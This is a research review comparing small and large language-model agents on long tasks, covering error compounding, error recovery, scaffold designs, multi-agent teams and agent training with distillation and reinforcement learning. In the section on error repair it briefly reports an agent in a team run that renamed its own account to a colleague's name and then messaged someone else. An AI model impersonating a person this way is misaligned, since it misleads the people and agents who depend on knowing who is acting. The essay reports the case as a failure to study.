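Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may help because it rewards correct results rather than likely text. Removing earlier reasoning from the history may also help, because the model then has to work out each turn afresh.

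Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about 1 trillion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Larger reasoning models still had longer horizons than smaller ones when each turn contained ten words.

Other studies have found similar copying in agents and programming models, but they disagree about the effect of size. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, just after a tool call had failed. Among four possible next actions, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the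 effect, so most of the problem was copying rather than a failure to understand the error.

In Gumaan's experiments, the copying effect was weaker in larger models. Similarly, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse when they saw their own failed program, but that this harm had faded at 7 billion. These findings conflict with the running-sum results, possibly because a failed tool call or program usually comes with an error message, which a more capable model can use. In the sums, the model gets no message that an earlier total was wrong.

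### Longer chains of tool calls

Real agents would use a calculator for the addition, so the running sum can show only that execution is one source of failure. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used a task closer to an agent's work, in which the agent follows a hidden chain and each tool call reveals only the next link. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B both always succeeded with two links. With four links, the smaller model succeeded 7% of the time and the larger one 100%. With eight, the rates were 13% and 87%, respectively.

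With sixteen links, the order reversed, and the smaller model scored 33% against 13%. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts at each length, so chance may explain the reversal. Chance is a harder explanation to accept for the 72-billion-parameter model's drop from 87% with eight links to 13% with sixteen, because at a constant error rate it should have completed sixteen about 76% of the time.

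The benefit of size is less regular in *SciAgentGym* (2026), which tests agents on scientific problems with tools for tasks such as computing molecular properties. The benchmark groups its problems by the number of steps they take:

| Qwen3-VL model | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.8% | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| 8B | 44.4% | 25.2% | 7.0% |
| 32B | 47.1% | 27.3% | 14.5% |
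| 235B | 57.1% | 22.6% | 4.6% |
| 32B, reasoning version | 45.3% | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| 235B, reasoning version | 46.8% | 27.4% | 17.4% |

The 4-billion-parameter model did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one on the shortest problems but fell behind on longer ones, as the compounding argument predicts. The ordinary 235-billion-parameter model does not fit the argument, because it scored highest on the shortest problems and lowest on the longest, where its reasoning version did best. The longest group has only 79 problems, and the 4B and 32B models differ there by about five.

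### Why the error rate is not constant

If *p* is constant, success rates should follow a particular curve as tasks get longer, and researchers have tried to check this against published results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes one such attempt, by the philosopher Toby Ord. In 2025, Ord observed that agents' results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task, which would give every agent a half-life. A year later, he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

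Zhao proves that these curves cannot settle the question. If some tasks are riskier than others but the risk within each task is constant, agents tend to fail the risky tasks early, so the attempts still going after an hour are mostly on safer tasks. The average risk appears to decline even though the risk within each task stays constant. The same curve can appear even if the risk rises within each task.

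The more direct test runs the same task at two lengths and compares accuracy on the steps they share. Zhao did this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps every time. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read in the longer version. The same step can therefore be harder in a longer task, so *p* measured on short tasks will tend to be too high for long ones.

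*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 23,392 runs of ten models. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on short tasks, but 25% of its runs on the longest tasks ended before it had completed the first subtask, compared with 1% on the shortest. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones, which were about four times as long. If its error rate had stayed constant, it would have completed about 33% of the long tasks (0.758⁴).

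The paper's averages don't support its conclusion that success generally falls faster than the constant-rate model predicts. The ten models' mean score fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas a constant rate would predict 34% (0.763⁴). Averaging over stronger and weaker models raises the expected figure somewhat, but probably not by 16 points. The constant-rate model can therefore overestimate one model's success and underestimate another's. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, reasonably treats the constant-rate model as a baseline rather than an established law.

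### Whether agents repair their mistakes

One reason agents score above the prediction is that they can correct their own mistakes, a skill that can matter as much as accuracy. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, the probability of an unrepaired mistake at each step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the horizon becomes roughly 1/(1 − *r*) times as long. For a model with *p* = 0.95, repairing half of its mistakes raises the horizon from 14 steps to 27, and repairing 90% of them raises it to 138.

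Small models seem to repair few of their mistakes. In *ReflectPO* (2026), another language model examined Qwen3-8B's runs on two tool-use benchmarks and found mistakes in 79% of the runs on one and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later recovered from 18.7% of its faulty steps. Recovery at that rate would lengthen a 14-step horizon to only 17 steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports much higher recovery in a different set of runs. Agents repaired an average of 71.9% of the errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. The difference doesn't prove that repair caused the successes, because mistakes on easy tasks may also be easier to fix.

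Comparisons within one model family suggest that size has a modest effect on recovery. *StateAlign* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3 models on conversations in which a tool had returned an error. On ToolSandbox, which gives a score out of 100 for how closely a run matches the expected one, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 68.0, 68.9 and 71.3. On another benchmark, after the same additional training, they completed 69.6%, 78.4% and 79.7% of the turns that contained an error. These figures could understate the benefit of size, because each model faced its own errors, and a larger model's errors may be rarer and harder to fix.

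Whether an agent recovers from an error also depends on how it learns of it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their tests, the right response to a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, was to repeat the call. When the error appeared in the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call at most 37% of the time. When the researchers removed the failed exchange and described the error in the user's message instead, the same five models nearly always repeated the call.

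On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately faulty tools, adding a note that described the error and recommended a response raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on temporary faults from 3% to 43%. Across all visible errors, the average gain was 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion, so the larger models evidently had much of the same weakness. A model's apparent inability to recover from errors can partly be a poor response to the usual layout of an agent's history.

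Strong models also recover less reliably as the work gets longer. *SkillHorizon* (2026) measured how often agents fixed a failed goal within the next three checks. The average across five models fell from 84.4% to 69.6% when the workload became about sixteen times larger, and every model got worse.

Agents often fail to act on evidence already available to them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the original mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In a separate example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. One early mistake made all the later work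 useless, so such a run is poorly described as a sum of small, independent errors.

### How an 8-billion-parameter agent fails on AppWorld

Qwen3-8B's failures on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, involve all of these problems. The model completes 5.4% of tasks, which average 9.8 calls to the apps. That would correspond to about 74% accuracy per call, against 93% for GPT-4o. Here the smaller model often gets individual calls wrong, so compounding widens a gap that is already large.

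Limited GPU memory added to the difficulty. The model's eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, took up 16 of the 24 gigabytes on the GPU that McClendon and colleagues used, and the rest had to hold the data the model keeps for each token in its context. Storing the parameters in about four bits each raised the context limit from 12,000 tokens to 32,768, but the compressed model solved only five of the 168 tasks, compared with nine for the full-precision model. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model mainly needed a longer context.

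The team asked GPT-4o to assign a main cause to each of 163 failures:

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Lost or mishandled login credentials | 46 |
| Faulty reasoning or planning | 43 |
| Wrong parameters in a call to an app | 29 |
| Missing call or wrong function name | 13 |
| Repeated loop | 3 |
| Badly formatted code | 2 |
| Failure to read all pages of a result | 2 |
| Context limit reached | 1 |
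| Other | 24 |

The paper attributes these counts to the full-precision model in one place and to the compressed model in another. Only the compressed model failed exactly 163 tasks, so the counts probably describe that model, which had a longer context. Nobody checked GPT-4o's classifications by hand.

In a rough grouping, about 47 failures involve memory (credentials and the context limit), 44 involve the form of a call or of the code, and 43 involve planning. These groups overlap because one kind of failure often led to another. In a typical failed run, the agent called an app function without first reading its instructions, despite being prompted to read them. It got a parameter wrong, received an error and guessed again instead of checking the instructions. The failed calls filled the context until the agent lost track of the access token it had obtained at login. It then logged in again,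 which used up more of the context, and sometimes repeated the cycle. GPT-4o could have classified such a run under credentials, parameters or loops, so the table's count of three loops understates how often repetition contributed to failures.

Credential problems were the main cause of 13 of the 54 failures on the easiest tasks and 22 of the 62 on the hardest. This fits the team's explanation that long runs push the token out of the context the model uses effectively, though harder tasks may also require more logins.

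Shortening the history can therefore help or hurt, depending on what it contains. In the running-sum task, only the latest total matters, and Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by deleting older turns along with the mistakes in them. When Mittal shortened the history in a mixture of tasks that included tracking several account balances, success fell faster as the tasks grew longer. An AppWorld agent is closer to the second case, because on its twentieth turn it may need a token from its third.

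The best way to tell a failure of ability from one of memory or format is to remove the suspected obstacle and run the agent again. Roig's database agent succeeded in every rollout once it was told to look up the table names, so it could already write the queries. The AppWorld agent gained much less from similar help. A scaffold that preserved credentials and corrected faulty calls cut wrong-parameter failures from 29 to 15, but planning failures rose from 43 to 54 and the agent completed only five more tasks. Many of the runs that had stopped at a badly formed call would probably have failed later because the model could not plan the rest of the task.

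## Can a better scaffold make up for a smaller model?

A scaffold can take over work that a small model does badly, such as keeping track of a password or checking whether a command has failed. It can also give the model extra work, such as writing a plan, criticising its own code or building its own tools. In published tests, changing the scaffold has more than doubled one small model's score and cut another's by two thirds. This may be because weak models benefit from scaffolds that take work off them, while only strong models benefit from scaffolds that add planning or self-criticism. The second claim has better evidence than the first.

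### Scaffolds that weak models could not use

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had language models redesign their own scaffold. They began with a short program, called an improver, that takes a piece of code and a function for scoring it, prompts a model for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Because the improver is itself code, the team could run it on itself.

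That required a way to score improvers. The team used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of ordinary problems, *D*. If *u* is the scoring function for a problem, *s* is the starting solution and *L* is the language model, then the score of an improver *I* is

*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)),

where the sum runs over the problems in *D*. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code to raise this score: *I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ(*û*, *I*ₜ, *L*). The scaffold changes from round to round, but the model's parameters stay the same.

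The test problem was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that shows whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and a few of the labels are wrong. The solution is a program that predicts the labels of new strings. Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained 3% or more.

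With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 had reasonable ideas for better improvers, such as genetic algorithms, but its code was often too simple or wrong. One of its strategies replaced text at random, with a small chance of changing each line. This did little harm to the short solution of a puzzle but damaged the longer code of the improver. Some of its other improvers accidentally returned the code they received unchanged, which ended all progress. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt.

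One of the improvers that GPT-4 produced also worked on five other problems without further changes. On random 3-SAT logic puzzles, for instance, it scored 75.1%, against 21.2% for the original improver. But the same model always redesigned the scaffold and then worked inside it. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-3.5 would have done well in an improver written by GPT-4, which would be more useful to know for someone who can run only a small model.

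*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a milder form of self-redesign to coding agents. It adds instructions for writing new tools during a task to the command-line scaffold mini-SWE-agent. After every step, a message prompts the model to consider whether another tool would help. One agent wrote a tool that edits files and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace, whereas the standard command for such edits gives no warning.

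The team tested several models on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and some of them on all 500:

| Model | 50 problems, mini-SWE-agent | 50 problems, Live-SWE-agent | All 500, mini-SWE-agent | All 500, Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 44% | 14% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 60% | 58% | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62% | 76% | 70.6% | 75.4% |

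GPT-5 nano solved 7 problems instead of 22, a drop too large to be chance. Xia and colleagues read its rollouts and found that it did not understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. The full benchmark hardly supports their conclusion that stronger models benefit more. On all 500 problems, GPT-5 mini gained 3.2 points, GPT-5 gained 3.4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 4.8, and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the four, gained 3.2. Gains this small could also be partly chance, since the scores for mini-SWE-agent came from earlier published runs. The results suggest that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit, between that of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, but that the benefit does not rise steadily above that level.

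*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested a scaffold that has the model write a short note about what went wrong after each failed attempt, then adds the note to the context of the next attempt. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 80% to 91%. The small open-weight model starchat-beta averaged 26% over eight trials both with and without the scaffold. The researchers concluded that the ability to self-correct emerges in stronger, larger models.

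Their results on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, don't fit that conclusion. Among agents that searched Wikipedia themselves, GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% and GPT-3.5 from 26% to 38%, the same gain of 12 points. The older text-davinci-003 rose from 30% to 55%. Its larger gain is uncertain because the test had only 100 questions, but the results give no sign that weaker models gained less.

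The source of the feedback may explain the difference. On HotPotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent knew when it had failed. On the programming problems, the model had to write its own tests, and bad tests give misleading feedback. Even GPT-4's tests were less reliable on MBPP, another set of programming problems, where about 16% of the solutions that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion lowered GPT-4's MBPP score from 80.1% to 77.1%. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, reflection without any tests lowered GPT-4's score from 60% to 52%. A weak model may therefore be able to use criticism well when something else reliably detects the failure, but outside a benchmark an agent rarely has the correct answer to check against.

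### Scaffolds built around a small model

McClendon and colleagues designed their AppWorld scaffold to address the failures they had found in Qwen3-8B. It runs the same model in three roles. When the history grows past about 6,000 tokens, a summariser condenses the middle of it, with instructions to copy credentials and other exact values word for word. The main agent then writes the next piece of code. Before the code runs, a corrector compares it with the documentation for the app functions it calls. The corrector does not receive the history, so it can't copy earlier mistakes.

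With this scaffold, the full-precision model completed 15 of the 168 tasks (8.9%) instead of 9 (5.4%). The 95% confidence intervals, 5.5–14.2% and 2.8–9.9%, overlap heavily. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, it is fairer to compare the tasks on which they differed, but this comparison is also inconclusive. Chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 3% of the time if the scaffold gained six tasks and lost none, and about 7% of the time if it gained seven and lost one. The compressed model's rise from 5 tasks to 10 makes a real improvement more likely.

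The six extra tasks that the full-precision model completed were all among the 57 easiest. It completed none of the other 111 with either scaffold. With the compressed model, the corrector alone raised the number of completed tasks from 5 to 8, and the summariser added two more. The corrector can also do harm on the hardest tasks. Because it has no history, it sometimes makes up a placeholder for an access token that the agent obtained many steps earlier.

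*Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, by the developer itayinbarr, reports a much larger gain. The developer ran Qwen3.5-9B, compressed to about four bits per parameter, on a laptop and tested it on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The model solved 43 exercises (19.1%) in Aider, a widely used coding scaffold, and an average of 45.6% over two runs in little-coder, the developer's own scaffold.

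Most of little-coder's features protect the model from its own bad habits:

- Its tool for writing files refuses to overwrite an existing file and directs the model to the editing tool instead. This happened at least once on about 57% of the exercises.
- It cuts off the model's reasoning after 2,048 tokens and makes it continue without further reasoning. This happened about 0.9 times per exercise.
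- It repairs badly formatted tool calls and stops repetitive loops.
- It adds short notes on tools and algorithms only when they seem relevant, and limits them to about 500 tokens per turn.

These counts show that the protections were active, but itayinbarr did not switch them off one at a time, so we don't know how much each one contributed. Much of the gain could come simply from little-coder giving the model more turns. Aider calls the model at most twice per exercise, and the second call includes the output of the failed tests. little-coder allows up to 20 turns, in which the agent can read files, edit them and respond to errors. little-coder would still have scored 37.6% without its second attempt at each exercise, but even a single attempt can contain many turns.

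The model also solved somewhat different exercises with each scaffold. In one comparison, it solved 69 exercises only with little-coder, 11 only with Aider, 32 with both and 113 with neither. It failed some exercises with both scaffolds in nearly every language, which suggests a limit in the model itself.

itayinbarr points out that little-coder's score is higher than those of GPT-4.5 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss on Aider's public leaderboard. Those models ran in Aider, so this shows that a small model in one scaffold can beat large models in another. It doesn't show how the large models would do in little-coder, where they might improve as well.

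### Three scaffolds and five models

Answering the question in the heading requires running several models in each of several scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this and published the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, a practice called preregistration. The questions came from GAIA, the research benchmark, with 53 from its easiest level and 86 from the next. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds:

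- **ReAct** is the ordinary agent loop.
- **Planner-actor-rater** uses the same model in three roles. The planner writes a list of steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a full plan without using any tools. A fresh copy of the model then receives the plan and follows it.

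The scores below leave out attempts that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's service:

| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Level 1: planner-actor-rater | Level 1: planner-then-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Level 2: planner-actor-rater | Level 2: planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
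| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models. The three Claude models fit this prediction well on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differs between models, but not in the predicted direction, and Starace rejected the prediction.

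The other three predictions had mixed results. As predicted, at least one model's Level 1 score varied by 10 points or more between scaffolds. The prediction that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1 largely held for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The prediction that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents was wrong, though only 16 questions had them.

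Opus's 28-point gap on Level 2 is probably overstated, because it leaves out unfinished attempts. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 348 did not finish, all of them with Claude models, and 314 of those ended when Anthropic's service returned an error. Counting these attempts as wrong shrinks the gap to 14 points, which is probably too low because some of them would have succeeded. But the error occurred when the scaffold had removed an earlier web address from the history, which tends to happen in long attempts, and long attempts are more common on hard questions. Only the two scaffolds with planners were affected, so leaving out these attempts inflates their scores. The true gap probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

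A bigger problem for the comparison is that the scaffolds had different tools. The two with planners had a search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser and no editor. Opus may have gained from the planning, the search tool or both. Starace acknowledges this and calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one, since their tools were identical.

In that comparison, which holds the tools equal, the weakest model, Haiku, was by far the most sensitive to the scaffold, as Starace had originally predicted. Its scores in the two planning scaffolds differed by 25 points on Level 1 and 26 on Level 2. Gemini's differed by 1 and 11, and every other model's differed by less than 5. Haiku is only one small model, and Gemini's 11 points show that strong models can be sensitive too, but the rejected prediction may be closer to the truth than the headline result suggests.

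Starace's results also show that a medium model in a good scaffold can beat a large one in a poor scaffold. On Level 2, Sonnet scored 74.4% in planner-actor-rater, while Opus scored 55.8% in ReAct. Haiku, the smallest of the three, couldn't beat Opus this way, since its best Level 2 score (50.7%) was below Opus's worst. When each model used its best scaffold, Opus scored highest, followed by Sonnet and then Haiku. The better scaffold also widened Opus's lead over Haiku, from 24 points in ReAct to 33 in planner-actor-rater.

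The models ran without extended reasoning, which limits how far these results apply. Starace had planned to use it but turned it off to control costs. GAIA's answers to these questions are also public, so the models may have learned some of them in training. That would inflate scores and could hide differences between scaffolds.

### No scaffold suits every model

Results from other benchmarks also vary by model. *Just a Wrapper?*, a post by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analysed the scores that Kapoor and colleagues had collected for 18 models, many of which had run in both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific research, the specialised scaffold has the model debug its own code, and it made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt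 others. Only about 58% of model pairs kept the same order under both scaffolds, where 50% would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, but say they can't show this with their data. They also calculate that differences between scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than differences between models, after adjusting for the benchmark and the cost of each run. This comparison probably understates the importance of the model, because stronger models usually cost more to run and adjusting for cost removes part of their advantage.

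In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) suggest that an elaborate scaffold can make a strong model perform worse. They wrote 82 tasks based on the work of a research intern, such as reviewing a manuscript or avoiding ideas that a supervisor has already rejected. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 68.3% of them in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest scaffold, compared with 64.6% in the more structured Hermes Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code. MiniMax-M2.7, a weaker open-weight model, scored between 56% and 58% in all three.

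The difference between Opus's best and worst scores is only five tasks, so chance could explain it. But Kimi K2.6, which had the lowest score in the study, showed the same pattern as Opus, the strongest model. It improved from 51.3% in Claude Code to 56.4% in mini-SWE-agent, almost as large a gain as Opus's. In one task, only Claude Code with Opus succeeded. The agent had to review a paper with fabricated experimental results, in which every number had the same trailing decimal digits. The other agents found minor flaws but missed the fabrication.

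A rival explanation is that models do best in scaffolds like those their developers used in training. Such familiarity may matter on some tasks, but it doesn't reliably determine which scaffold is best. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains Claude in its own scaffold, Claude Code, and they found that Claude models did exceptionally well in it on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. On the research-intern tasks, however, Opus did worst in Claude Code.

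### When a team of agents helps

Planner-actor-rater is a small team of agents that all use the same model. Starace compared it with a single agent, ReAct, for five models at two levels of difficulty, making ten comparisons. Teams seem to help less when a single agent already does well. In the five comparisons where the single agent scored above 69%, the team scored between 2 points lower and 6 points higher. In the other five, the team gained 13 to 28 points, except with Haiku on Level 1, where it gained only 2.

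A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain this pattern. On Level 2, the team raised GPT-5.5 from 76.4% to 77.9%, multiplying its odds of success by about 1.1, and raised Opus from 55.8% to 83.7%, multiplying its odds by about 4. If the ceiling were the only obstacle for GPT-5.5, its team could have at least matched the 83.7% that Opus's team scored. But the difference in tools affects all these comparisons. The Claude models may have used ReAct's browser badly, in which case a single agent with the search tool might have done as well as the team.

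It is also unclear whether stronger models need the team less. Opus gained more from the team than Haiku did on Level 2 but nothing on Level 1, so the same model can need help with hard questions and manage easy ones alone. Starace concludes that a model's family matters more than its tier, since all three Claude models gained on Level 2 while Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained little. This describes the results more than it establishes a general rule, because the other two families were represented by only one model each.

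Starace looked for a reason in how the agents handled errors. On Level 2, attempts with a tool error still ended in the right answer 57% of the time with planner-actor-rater, 51% with planner-then-executor and 38% with ReAct. A rater could catch an error and send the work back. But this measure is the success rate among attempts with an error, so it will usually be higher in any scaffold with higher scores. The scaffolds with planners also made far fewer tool calls, about 9 and 6 per attempt compared with 22 for ReAct, so fewer of their attempts may have included an error, and those that did may have been different kinds of attempt.

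A team can also combine models with different strengths. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this to generate practice tasks for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. GPT-4.1 reads the screen and describes the next action in words, because the researchers found it good at planning. A second model, trained for computer use, turns the description into an exact click or keystroke. Starace used one model for all roles to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the models, so those results don't cover teams that mix models. A large planner with small executors, or the reverse, might do better or worse than any team in that study.

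AgentSynth also shows the appeal of dividing work into short pieces. One agent proposes a simple task of at most ten steps, the pair of models attempts it, another agent checks the result, and yet another proposes a follow-up. After several rounds, the system merges the pieces into one long task. Agents given the whole task at once succeeded less often as the number of pieces grew, from 18% on tasks made of one piece to 4% on tasks made of six.

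This isn't proof that a team can complete long tasks that a single agent can't. When the pair of models only partly completes a piece, AgentSynth rewrites the description to match what they did, and the next piece starts from wherever they ended up. A user with a fixed goal can't change it to suit the agent's mistakes, so the hard part, choosing pieces that add up to the goal, remains. The check between pieces is also imperfect, agreeing with human judges on 88% of a sample of tasks.

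### Taking work off the model or adding to it

The clearest support for the explanation comes from cases where a weak model's mistake in the added work affected everything after it. In STOP, a faulty improver wrote the next improver. In planner-then-executor, Haiku wrote a plan before using any tools, and the executor was told to follow it even if the first search showed that it was wrong. Haiku scored half as high on Level 1 as it did in planner-actor-rater, where the planner could revise the plan after each rejection. In Live-SWE-agent, GPT-5 nano had to decide after every step whether to build a tool, which gave it many more chances to make a mistake.

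Other results don't fit so easily. Planner-actor-rater also requires the model to plan and to criticise itself, yet Haiku scored 19 points higher with it than with ReAct on Level 2, or 11 points higher if attempts with errors count as wrong. The search tool may account for some of that gain. GPT-3.5 gained as much as GPT-4 from criticising its own failures on HotPotQA, and GPT-5 mini gained about as much as GPT-5 from making its own tools. On ScienceAgentBench, all the models did better when they debugged their own code.

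In many of these exceptions, the model did not have to detect its own mistakes unaided. HotPotQA's scaffold checked the answers, and running a program shows at once whether it crashes. The AppWorld corrector, an 8-billion-parameter model criticising itself, was given the correct documentation. It did best where the documentation contained what it needed and failed where it needed a token from the history. Weak models may therefore be able to plan and criticise if the scaffold supplies reliable information about what went wrong.

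But reliable feedback isn't always enough. STOP's improvers had an accurate scoring function, and GPT-3.5 still made them worse on average. In planner-actor-rater, by contrast, Haiku did better with its rater, which had no answer key, than with an unrevised plan. Feedback probably helps only if the model can do the task, and rewriting a program that rewrites programs was too hard for GPT-3.5.

The other half of the explanation, that taking work off the model helps weak models most, has hardly been tested. The AppWorld scaffold and little-coder both take a lot of work off the model, but their developers ran each with only one small model. Strong models also sometimes lose credentials and overwrite files by mistake, so they might gain as much. Wang and colleagues' results are weak evidence that elaborate scaffolds help strong models less, since the differences amount to a handful of tasks.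 A direct test would run little-coder with both Qwen3.5-9B and a much larger model from the same generation, switching off the scaffold's protections one at a time. If the larger model gained just as much, little-coder would be a better scaffold for small and large models alike, and the gap between them would remain.

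## Can training or open-weight models close the gap?

Training changes the model itself rather than the program around it. Developers usually turn a small model into an agent in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the actions in successful rollouts, often ones that a larger model produced. Training on a larger model's output is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the small model attempts tasks itself, a program checks the results, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

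Fine-tuning usually comes first because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to go better than others. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times. If attempt *i* earns the reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one pass and one failure is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸, where *p* is the model's success rate on that task. This is 96% for *p* = 0.34 but 15% for *p* = 0.02. A small model that almost never succeeds learns very slowly until it has some good attempts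 to imitate.

### From a broken program to a trained agent

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to fix bugs. One is a dense model with 4 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion and uses 3.3 billion per token.

The team needed many bugs with tests that could check a fix. It started with over 1,000 GitHub projects and kept 77 that it could install and test automatically. It ran each project's tests to find which functions they covered, then had a language model plant bugs in those functions. Giving that model the relevant tests and limiting it to tested functions raised the share of usable tasks from 35% to 51% on a sample of 25 projects. The pipeline produced about 140,000 candidate tasks, and 60,000 remained after the team removed trivial bugs, unreliable tests and descriptions that gave away the fix.

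The teachers were Claude and MiniMax 2.5, a large open-weight model. Even their successful rollouts included wasted steps, such as reading the same file twice. To produce shorter examples, the teacher proposed several actions at each step, and a checker with access to the bug's location chose the most useful one. A second pass deleted steps that did not affect the result.

For reinforcement learning, the team combined the test result with a score *s* between 0 and 1 from another trained model. That model judged the rollout against a checklist written for the task, covering points such as whether the agent edited the right function. The reward was

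- (1 − γ)*s* if the tests failed
- γ + (1 − γ)*s* if they passed,

with γ between ½ and 1. If γ is 0.8, for instance, failed attempts earn between 0 and 0.2 and successful ones between 0.8 and 1. Any success beats any failure, but a group of failures can still teach the model something.

The scoring model also guided the finished agent. At each step, the agent proposed several actions and carried out the one with the highest score. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

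| Method | 4B model | 30B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary successful rollouts | 33.6% | 56.4% | 22.8 |
| Fine-tuning on shortened rollouts | 37.8% | 59.2% | 21.4 |
| Shortened rollouts, then reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 63.5% | 24.6 |
| The same, with guided search | 40.7% | 71.2% | 30.5 |

Reinforcement learning added only 1.1 points to the 4-billion-parameter model's score, so nearly all of its final score came from imitation. When the team rewarded only the test result, the model ended at 36.2%, lower than before reinforcement learning, though the difference was eight tasks and could be chance. Guided search added 7.7 points to the larger model's score and 1.8 to the smaller one's. Han and colleagues suggest that the stronger model produces better options for the search to choose from.

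The same methods therefore improved both models but left the smaller one further behind. The larger model uses fewer parameters per token, so the results again match total parameters better than parameters used per token, as they did for AgentFounder.

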